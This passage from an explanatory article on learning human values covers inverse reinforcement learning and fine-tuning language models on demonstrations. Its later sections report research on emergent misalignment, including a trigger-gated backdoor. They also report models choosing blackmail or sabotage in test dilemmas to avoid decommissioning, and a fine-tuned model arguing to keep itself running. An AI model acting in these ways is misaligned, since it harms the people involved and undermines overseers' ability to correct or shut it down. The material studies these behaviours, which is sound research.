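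The remaining option is to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent, and call it a promising first try. Another approach trains the planner on tasks where the learner already knows the reward. Neither contradicts the theorem, because starting with a nearly rational planner is an assumption about the person, and knowing some of the rewards is extra information. The second approach looks more useful for learning immediate goals than ultimate ones, since an experimenter can tell someone to reach a square on a grid but can't assign them a purpose in life.

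### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Every learner has to assume something about the demonstrator, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless when data is unlimited. Under their stricter standard, an error is harmless if the learned reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

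The noisy-rational rule meets the stricter standard even if the learner has the wrong $\beta$. Behaviour depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the action values, so a learner that assumes $\beta$ is 4 when it is really 2 infers rewards half as large, and halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful, because Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the exact probability of every action and can infer rewards of any size. A learner with a few recordings and a limited range of rewards has less freedom to rescale, and may have to interpret a mistake as a deliberate choice.

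By the looser standard, the noisy-rational rule tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, such as someone who picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The assumption that people are perfectly optimal tolerates no error. By the stricter standard, maximum-causal-entropy IRL, a close relative of the maximum-entropy method, tolerates errors only in its noise level.

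A wrong discount factor is harmful by both standards. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, however small the error. In 2023 they had suspected that it would.

Suppose a person can go straight out, which earns 1, or go through a cloakroom first, which earns nothing on the first step and 1 on the second. A second reward function adds a shaping term that gives 18 for entering the cloakroom and takes away 20 for leaving it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't use behaviour to tell the two reward functions apart. The table shows what happens if the true discount factor is 0.89.

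| Reward function | Straight out | Through the cloakroom, at 0.9 | Through the cloakroom, at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| With shaping | 1 | 18 − 0.9 × 19 = 0.90 | 18 − 0.89 × 19 = 1.09 |

The shaping cancels at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.89 it makes the detour look best. In general, a potential of $x$ on the cloakroom adds $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,x$ to the value of the detour, where $\gamma_1$ is the discount factor used for the shaping and $\gamma_2$ is the one used to evaluate it. The smaller the gap, the larger $x$ must be to reverse the preference. It must be above 11 for a gap of 0.01 and above 101 for a gap of 0.001.

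The theorem holds for any gap because it covers the worst case over all reward functions, including ones with enormous rewards that almost cancel. It may therefore overstate the practical danger. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid the problem, if the true one is still among them.

To measure the error, they first strip each reward function of shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. They then scale what is left to length 1, giving $s(R)$, and compute

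$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert_2$$

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. With any error in the discount factor, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is also the distance between a real preference and complete indifference. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards, but by this formula two rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart. The result is therefore slightly less drastic than they suggest, but still bad for anyone trying to learn what a person values.

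The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about what actions do. For example, pressing "right" on a grid might move the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for all three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the corresponding moves left the opposite scores. Pressing "right" earns an average of 1 under either function, so behaviour on this grid can't separate them. On a grid where the controls are exact, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

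Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If someone barely prefers one action to another, they might take the preferred action 50.1% of the time, and a small sampling error can reverse the apparent preference. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't solve this, because most of a large reward may be shaping that doesn't affect any choice.

### How a wrong horizon can still predict well

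Xu and colleagues found that a discount factor below the expert's real one can help when demonstrations are scarce. This seems to conflict with the results above, but they measured agreement with the expert's actions and planned with the same discount factor they had used to infer the reward, so an error in the discount factor can cancel out. In the cloakroom example, a learner that assumes 0.9 and then plans with 0.9 goes straight out under either reward function, just as the person does.

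Skalse and Abate compare the learned reward with the true one under a single discount factor, so nothing offsets the error. They also assume unlimited data, which removes the advantage a short horizon has when there are few recordings.

### People who are wrong about the world

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to infer what the person believed.

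Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this for beliefs about how actions affect the world. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally according to their own internal model $T$, which may be wrong. The person's action values then satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

and the person picks actions by the noisy-rational rule with $\beta = 1$. The learner watches the person on practice tasks where it knows $R$, and looks for the $T$ that makes their actions most probable. It can then use that $T$ to infer goals on new tasks.

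One practice task isn't enough to infer the person's beliefs. If the person is trying to reach a target, the learner can explain anything they do by assuming they think every button takes them straight there. This resembles the contrived explanations above, but with false beliefs instead of strange planners. Several tasks with different targets rule it out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour on all of them.

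In the first simulation in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the person moved around a grid of 49 squares with mistaken beliefs about the controls, so they might press "left" expecting to go down. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each practice task. It recovered the beliefs well when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but the problem was much harder when the mix-up varied from square to square. In a second simulation, the person didn't know about inertia and thought that the controls set their speed directly, and the learner recovered both errors.

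Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer rewards from demonstrations with scrambled controls. Standard IRL failed because it assumed that the person knew what the buttons did. IRL recovered accurate rewards when it instead used the beliefs learned from practice tasks. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the learned beliefs, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

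Twelve people then played a lunar lander game, with and without help. The learner inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which would explain why they kept hitting the ground. For each button press, the assistant worked out where the player expected to go and chose the action that would take them there. With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and they took 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

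Nobody can check the inferred beliefs directly, so the evidence for them is that the assistance worked. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed, and the study had no condition that only slowed the craft down. The study also didn't test whether the method can infer unknown goals from real people. The assistance depended only on where a player wanted to be a moment later, which is a very short-term goal.

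People can also leave things out of their picture of a task without believing anything false. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) calls for inferring this simplified picture, or **construal**, together with the person's values. Suppose the locked room has an unlocked side door, and the person fetches the key anyway. The learner starts out 90% confident that the person only wants to get out and 10% confident that they dislike the side door. Someone who dislikes the side door would fetch the key 95% of the time, while someone who noticed the door and only wanted to get out would do so 5% of the time.

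A learner that assumes the person noticed the side door now gives "only wants to get out" a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

If it allows a 30% chance that the person left the side door out of their plans, and would then fetch the key 95% of the time, it gets

$$\frac{0.9 \times (0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95)}{0.9 \times (0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95) + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.75$$

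In the paper's experiments, people made this kind of allowance when they interpreted someone else's actions. The calculation depends heavily on the 30% figure, though, and a machine has to get that figure from somewhere.

### Demonstrators who teach

So far, the demonstrator has performed a task while the learner watched. A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, treats the person and the machine as players in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

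In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes either two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90 more, and the 92 paperclips would be worth about 47.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth only 1, but the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Making one of each is the better choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Acting optimally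 on the task alone is therefore not always the best way to demonstrate it.

This works only if the robot expects to be taught. A robot that assumed a perfectly optimal worker could explain one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Conversely, if the person makes one of each out of habit, a robot that expects to be taught will mistake the habit for a deliberate signal about $\theta$.

People seem to change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had people move through grids in which some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. People who were only doing the task tended to take efficient routes, while those trying to show someone else which tiles were safe went out of their way to step on safe colours. Standard IRL algorithms learned more from the people who were showing, even though those algorithms assume that demonstrators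 are simply doing the task. Deliberate demonstrations may therefore be better evidence of goals than the much larger supply of recordings of people who weren't trying to teach.

Cooperative IRL is hard to put into practice because the robot has to plan while uncertain about the goal, and the number of possible goals can be enormous. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, tackles this problem in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what it is, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward, then uses those predictions in a search like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

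The assistant did better than those trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without this kind of search. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that inferring a goal can work better than copying when the person is currently working on that goal. The assistant had to work out which house the person was building, but not why they wanted a house, and it could correct itself as the walls went up.

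## Language models trained on human examples

A recording of someone placing blocks in Minecraft doesn't show why they want a house, but people often write down reasons like that. A language model learns by predicting text, which includes many of these reasons next to the actions they explain. It might therefore learn deeper goals than a machine trained only on silent recordings.

### Text as a demonstration

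For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next **token**, a word or part of a word. An action only adds that token to the text. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict every token in an enormous collection of documents, each a demonstration by whoever wrote it. **Supervised fine-tuning** then applies the same log loss to a much smaller set of prompts and good answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as essentially behaviour cloning. Fine-tuning shares behaviour cloning's weakness that the model's own mistakes become part of the text it continues.

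People wrote most pretraining text, but in many of the experiments below, another model or a search program generated the fine-tuning answers. These experiments are good tests of whether imitation generalizes to new cases, but weaker evidence about learning from people.

Written demonstrations can include the purpose of an action. Suppose a model is trained on 100 stories about people leaving rooms, and in five of them the door is already open, so no one fetches a key. A model that has learned only that people fetch keys might assign that action a probability of 0.95 in every story. Its total log loss on this choice would be about 20, with 15 coming from the five open doors. A model that has learned why people fetch keys could assign the right continuation a probability of 0.95 every time, for a total loss of about 5. Learning what actions are for can therefore lower a model's loss, although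 this choice accounts for only a tiny part of the loss on the 100 stories.

However, a stated reason is still only behaviour. People misstate their reasons, and a novelist who explains why a murderer killed someone probably just wants to entertain the reader. A model has to represent the murderer's goals to predict the novel well, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

### Style, rules and ability

Early experiments suggested that fine-tuning teaches models very little beyond style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style more than its ability. Human raters thought the results competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests found little improvement on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

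In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn the rule behind their examples. They compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores the model's own answers. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

One task was a card game where the player has to make 24 from four cards. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model gave its moves as compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct steps through the streets under the changed rules.

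| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, from images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning made every result worse, while RL improved them all, though not by much in the card game. But RL failed without prior fine-tuning, because the model's answers were too rambling to score, and it couldn't fix a model that had been fine-tuned too heavily.

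A fall from 81% to 1% looks more like a misunderstanding than a lost skill. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and identified the misunderstanding. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves, while some test prompts specified numbers instead. They also built a fake test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The results below are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

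| Training | Original puzzles | Numbered moves | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, with varied names for the moves | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, with varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

The model trained only on answers could solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions, which had been the same in every example. Replacing the names of the moves with random words in each training example got the model to follow the instructions. Harder puzzles also required examples that included the reasoning behind each move. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' examples lacked this reasoning.

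The comparison with RL is less convincing. The worked reasoning came from another model trained with RL on the same tasks, so the fine-tuned model was copying reasoning learned through RL. The RL baseline was also weak in some cases, solving only 43% of the original puzzles with Llama as the base model.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at a different imbalance, in which RL generated eight attempts per problem whereas fine-tuning usually gets a single correct answer. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. When they gave fine-tuning as many attempts as RL, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers, the two generalised about equally well. The larger dataset covered more of the rare ways of solving a problem, which may be why it helped. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% attempts from the RL-trained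 model and 10% from a larger model did better than RL, but here too most of the examples came from RL.

Some of the gap in general reasoning may come from differences in style. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%. A model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score much higher, so this model was probably giving its answers in a format that couldn't be scored.

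The loss itself may contribute to the problem. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite fine-tuning as a kind of RL. If $y^*$ is the demonstrated token after text $x$, then

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction acts as a reward. It is about 1.1 for a demonstrated token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, but 100 for one with a probability of 0.01. The model therefore changes most in response to tokens to which it gives low probabilities, whether they matter or are only quirks of the demonstrator. Multiplying each token's loss by its probability removes this effect, and it improved results on several difficult benchmarks.

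### Insecure code and the reason for it

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on questions unrelated to its training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In response to a philosophical question, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

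*Emergent Misalignment* first reported this effect in 2025 and called it **emergent misalignment**. Its most informative result came from a control in which the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment didn't appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code doesn't produce it either.

The infants who watched an adult press a light with her forehead made a similar distinction, depending on whether they could see a reason for her to do it that way.

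One explanation is that the model treats its examples as evidence about who wrote them. Suppose it starts out 2% confident that it is imitating someone malicious. A malicious programmer inserts a flaw 90% of the time, and an ordinary one does so by accident 5% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

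and after two it is about 0.87. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer will write it, so the probability stays at 2%. The model could express the same suspicion in its answers about philosophy, because a malicious author would be malicious there too.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this account by identifying a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data share. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. This is good evidence that fine-tuning selects a character the model had already learned to imitate, although it doesn't show that the model reasons about authors in anything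 like the way the formula describes.

The change is also uneven across prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activations a question produces before fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned the model's answer will be afterwards. In another of the 2025 experiments, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would miss the problem.

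These results concern single answers more than plans. They show that a model can infer something broader than the demonstrated task, but it could express a villain's opinions about humanity without having a villain's long-term objective.

### Inferring a reward from example answers

In one sense, fine-tuning already infers a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting, fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The formula from Cao and colleagues makes the connection easy to see. Choosing a token always has the same effect, so with a noise level of 1 and no discounting, the rewards that explain a model $\pi$ are

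$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - v(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward for each token is the log of its probability, which adds nothing to what copying had already learned. The choice of $v$ remains open, as it was for the locked room.

Other methods learn a separate reward that describes good answers more generally. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this as an alternative to asking people to compare answers, which is expensive and produces noisy data. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, keep the reward small enough for a person to inspect. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for their main experiment, with separate answers for adults and children.

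The method, PARED, first has the model being trained, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, answer the same kinds of prompts. It then reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the answer's length, and five proportions that describe its topics. Another language model assigns the two scores.

A logistic regression then learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. It uses the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has only 44 weights and a constant for each audience. The reward for an answer is $\log D$, where $D$ is the regression's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer with $D = 0.9$ gets a reward of about −0.1, and one with $D = 0.1$ gets about −2.3.

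RL trains the model to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. As the model's answers change, PARED refits the regression to recent answers and continues training. This resembles adversarial IRL but lacks the part that separates the reward from shaping.

The table compares PARED with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The figures show how often a language model judge preferred each method's answer to the original model's, excluding ties.

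| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED worked best as a second stage after fine-tuning when there were plenty of demonstrations, but with few it did somewhat better than fine-tuning even on its own. The gain after fine-tuning suggests that the demonstrations contained information that copying hadn't extracted. However, direct preference optimisation, another kind of extra training, also helped. It trains the model to favour the demonstrations over its own earlier answers, and it reached 82.0% after fine-tuning.

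Simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning gave 73.8%, which was worse than fine-tuning alone, so the weights that PARED inferred from the demonstrations were useful in this case. With a Gemma model, however, maximising the scores gave 75.9% and PARED gave only 61.8%.

The clearest failure involved answer length, in a run where Wiliński and colleagues fitted the regression once and then froze it. The fitted reward gave longer answers higher scores, and the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the regression scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the model only about 8% of the time. The judge preferred these answers to the original model's answers 58.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% when PARED kept refitting the regression. Ibarz and colleagues similarly found that agents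 playing Atari games exploited frozen reward networks.

Because the reward had so few parts, Wiliński and colleagues could find the weight responsible. But having so few parts also limits how well the regression can infer the deeper goals behind the demonstrations. It might learn that answers for children should be more cautious, but none of its eight numbers represents the reason. The designers chose those numbers, and the demonstrations determined only their weights.

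### Giving the reasons

If a stated purpose can change what a model learns from an example, developers can deliberately supply one. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall the text of a safety policy and reason about it before answering. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document about their intended values and behaviour.

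Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of adding reasons to examples. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of model-written answers.

| Additional training | Size, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
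|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the model refusing to do what the test tempted it to do, yet these refusals alone helped much less than adding reasons did. The last dataset looked very different from the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice in a chat. It led to the best overall result on a broader automated audit, while training on dilemmas similar to the test's improved the test results but made little difference elsewhere.

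More than the reasons changed, however. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without this step the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, although the models were pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a simpler test of the same idea. They trained a small model to put a box around its final answer to mathematics questions, then asked it about other subjects. Trained on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that it always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. It was just as high when the boxed part of each answer contributed nothing to the loss,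 so the sentence was enough to teach the habit.

An irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, so the content of the reason seems to matter, but comparing examples with and without reasons can exaggerate how much. The boxing sentence is also more a rule than a reason, since it doesn't explain what the box is for.

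Their experiment on animal welfare had a better control. One set of answers gave practical advice with reasons about animal suffering, and the other gave the same advice with ordinary practical reasons. Training on the first set made the model show more concern for animals on new questions, while it still answered coding questions normally.

Other work teaches a model to apply principles it wasn't trained on. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reflect on whatever principles the prompt contains. On principles left out of training, judges preferred the trained models' responses to those from ordinary prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model, and to those from a prompt that explicitly asked for the same kind of reflection in 66.8% to 86.9%. The advantage also extended to medical and financial principles. This training helps models follow instructions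 in unfamiliar cases, but a person still has to supply the principles.

A model can also learn to produce good reasons without acting on them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards agreement between a model's stated principles and its behaviour, and agreement improved even for principles left out of training. The method can increase agreement by changing either the behaviour or the explanation. Changing only the explanation makes the model's account of its goals more accurate but doesn't improve the goals.

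### Do models learn self-preservation from text?

People value survival both for its own sake and because they need to be alive to do anything else. They have written a lot about both reasons, including stories in which machines fight to stay switched on. A model trained on this text could learn to treat its own survival as important even when staying on benefits nobody.

In one version of the blackmail test, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads emails revealing that a company executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often explained that they couldn't serve their goal after being decommissioned. This is sound instrumental reasoning, but an AI character in a thriller would say the same thing, so the explanation doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

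Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mostly from pretraining. At the time, Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model could use tools and act alone, it may have behaved like the AI characters in stories it was pretrained on. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

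This shows that text can change the behaviour, but not that text originally caused it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The effect of the name suggests that Claude's safety training was tied to the Claude character, but the underlying tendency could still have come from another source.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a rival explanation from researchers at Palisade, who suggest that self-preserving behaviour comes partly from RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding. A model that gets around obstacles completes more tasks and earns more reward, and it might treat being shut down as another obstacle. On this account, the model would develop the instrumental goal even if its training data contained no stories about machines that want to live.

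Kutasov and colleagues argue against a similar explanation because alignment kept improving during RL. But they ran that RL on tasks about avoiding harm, which they had chosen as the most likely to reduce misalignment, so the improvement is weak evidence about RL on mathematics and coding. Better evidence for their view comes from Engels and colleagues, whose work de la Fuente and Conmy cite. They found that many safety-related properties of Google's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning rather than later RL, though this finding isn't specifically about self-preservation.

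De la Fuente and Conmy found more direct evidence that examples are enough to produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned a small model on single answers in which an AI explains why its continued operation matters, then tested it in 36 longer conversations about shutdown or replacement. The version trained on the most explicit reasons argued most strongly for its survival. In one conversation, the model worked at a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running because of everything it had learned about the users' problems.

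That experiment taught self-preservation deliberately, so it doesn't show how much a model picks up from ordinary text. A better test would train one model on the full pretraining data and another on the same data without stories about AI survival, then measure self-preservation in both before and after RL on mathematics and coding. If both explanations are partly right, the model trained on the stories would show more self-preservation before RL, and RL would increase it in both models.

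## The case for learning narrow goals and the case for learning ultimate ones

Developers who don't want a machine to pick up its goals by accident have to decide which goals it should learn. Christiano grants that ambitious value learning is naturally appealing in theory, but he thinks AI safety researchers have dismissed narrow value learning too quickly.

### Christiano's case for narrow goals

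His argument has four premises:

1. People have clear instrumental goals, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems, and a machine could learn these well enough to pursue them in new situations.
2. A machine that understands people's immediate aims can help them deliberate, and so help them find out what they value more deeply.
3. People with such help can form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves.
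4. People may have no unified long-term preferences for a machine to find.

He concludes that good narrow learning would make even very capable systems much easier to control, though he says nobody understands the connection well yet.

Acquiring resources and understanding the world better are two more of his examples of instrumental goals. A machine could use all its ingenuity on goals like these, so its users wouldn't have to fall behind their competitors. Whatever the machine acquired would stay under their control. The machine would need a reliable concept of control, but it wouldn't have to settle questions where people's own intuitions conflict. Researchers can test whether a machine detects a loss of control in situations outside its training, but no experiment can settle whether someone who always follows a machine's persuasive advice is still in control, because that depends on what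 people value about control.

Instrumental goals also go out of date. People would stop wanting dollars if dollars no longer bought anything, and Shah says that by default a narrow learner wouldn't know this had happened. A learner with a general concept of resources might cope, but to work out what a resource is worth in a new situation, it would probably need some idea of what people would use it for. Shah expects the machine to have some idea of people's ultimate goals, such as that they don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering, even if it can't turn this into a function to maximise. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the narrow learner needs some of the knowledge about ultimate goals that it was supposed to do without.

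Hadfield-Menell describes a partial remedy in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). A designer gives a robot a reward function with three kinds of terrain in mind (grass, gravel and gold), and the robot then meets a fourth. If the robot considers which environments the designer had in mind, it can tell that its reward function may not apply to the new terrain. This would help a machine notice that a goal is out of date, but not work out what should replace it.

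A machine that is unsure what a person wants can ask, or at least avoid doing anything irreversible. Whether it has reason to do so depends on its planning horizon. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which of two tasks a person wants, the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking delays the work by four steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, asking first is worth 0.66 and guessing is worth 0.6, so the assistant should ask. With a discount factor of 0.5, asking is worth only 0.06, so it should guess. Giving a machine a short planning horizon can therefore make it less careful.

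Christiano argues that a machine could help people deliberate by catching mistakes that go against their immediate aims, such as a slip in a calculation, without knowing their deeper values. People could also have more time, more advisers and better tools. What they then judged good could serve as the definition of what is good for them.

One objection is that deliberation may be safe only because people can't do everything they want along the way. Someone might want to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. They can't do that now, and may later realise it would have been a bad idea, but a capable assistant could make it possible. Experiments could show how a particular kind of help changes people's conclusions, but not whether the new conclusions are closer to what they really value.

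Christiano doubts that people have unified preferences, because they don't know how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, or what they enjoy at the moment against what they want to have done. These conflicts also affect short-term goals, so they don't by themselves favour narrow learning. The advantage of narrow learning is that it has a lower standard of success. Where preferences are inconsistent, Christiano is content with a machine that does at least as well as a person and makes only the improvements that people would reliably recognise as improvements.

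### Plans that people would never make

Christiano raises the main objection to narrow learning himself. It can be set out like this:

1. A sufficiently capable machine will find long-term plans that are much better than people's and very different from them.
2. People will want to use those plans.
3. People's present subgoals can't show which of those plans are good, because the plans may not include them.
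4. The machine therefore has to know what people ultimately want.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives an example from chess. AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping it usually helps win the game, but it will sacrifice the queen when doing so wins. A program that had learned only to protect its queen would not make that sacrifice.

The claim about subgoals is too strong, because some instrumental goals apply to almost any plan. A machine that has learned that people want to stay in control can reject a brilliant plan that takes control away from them. But it can't choose between a plan that makes people richer and one that gives them more free time if both leave them in control. People could make that choice themselves if the machine explained the consequences well enough. The case for learning narrow goals therefore depends largely on whether people, with help,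 can judge plans they could never have come up with, which is an empirical question.

Learning ultimate goals well enough to do without people's judgement is very demanding. Shah compares it to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction of the road and every other car's movements. A car with sensors needs only to correct its errors as they arise, and a machine that serves people can do the same by using new information about what they want. Shah notes that the comparison is imperfect because the car's programmer knows the destination, whereas people don't fully know their ultimate goals.

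A person may have no single set of ultimate values for a machine to learn. Someone who hears one convincing moral argument before another may end up with different values than if they had heard them in the opposite order. Research could measure how often this happens, but more data about a person won't settle which of their possible later selves a machine should serve, because that is a question about values. One proposal is to learn first how people want to work out their values, and then learn their values from lives lived that way. This assumes that people are right about how they want to work out their values, which they may not be.

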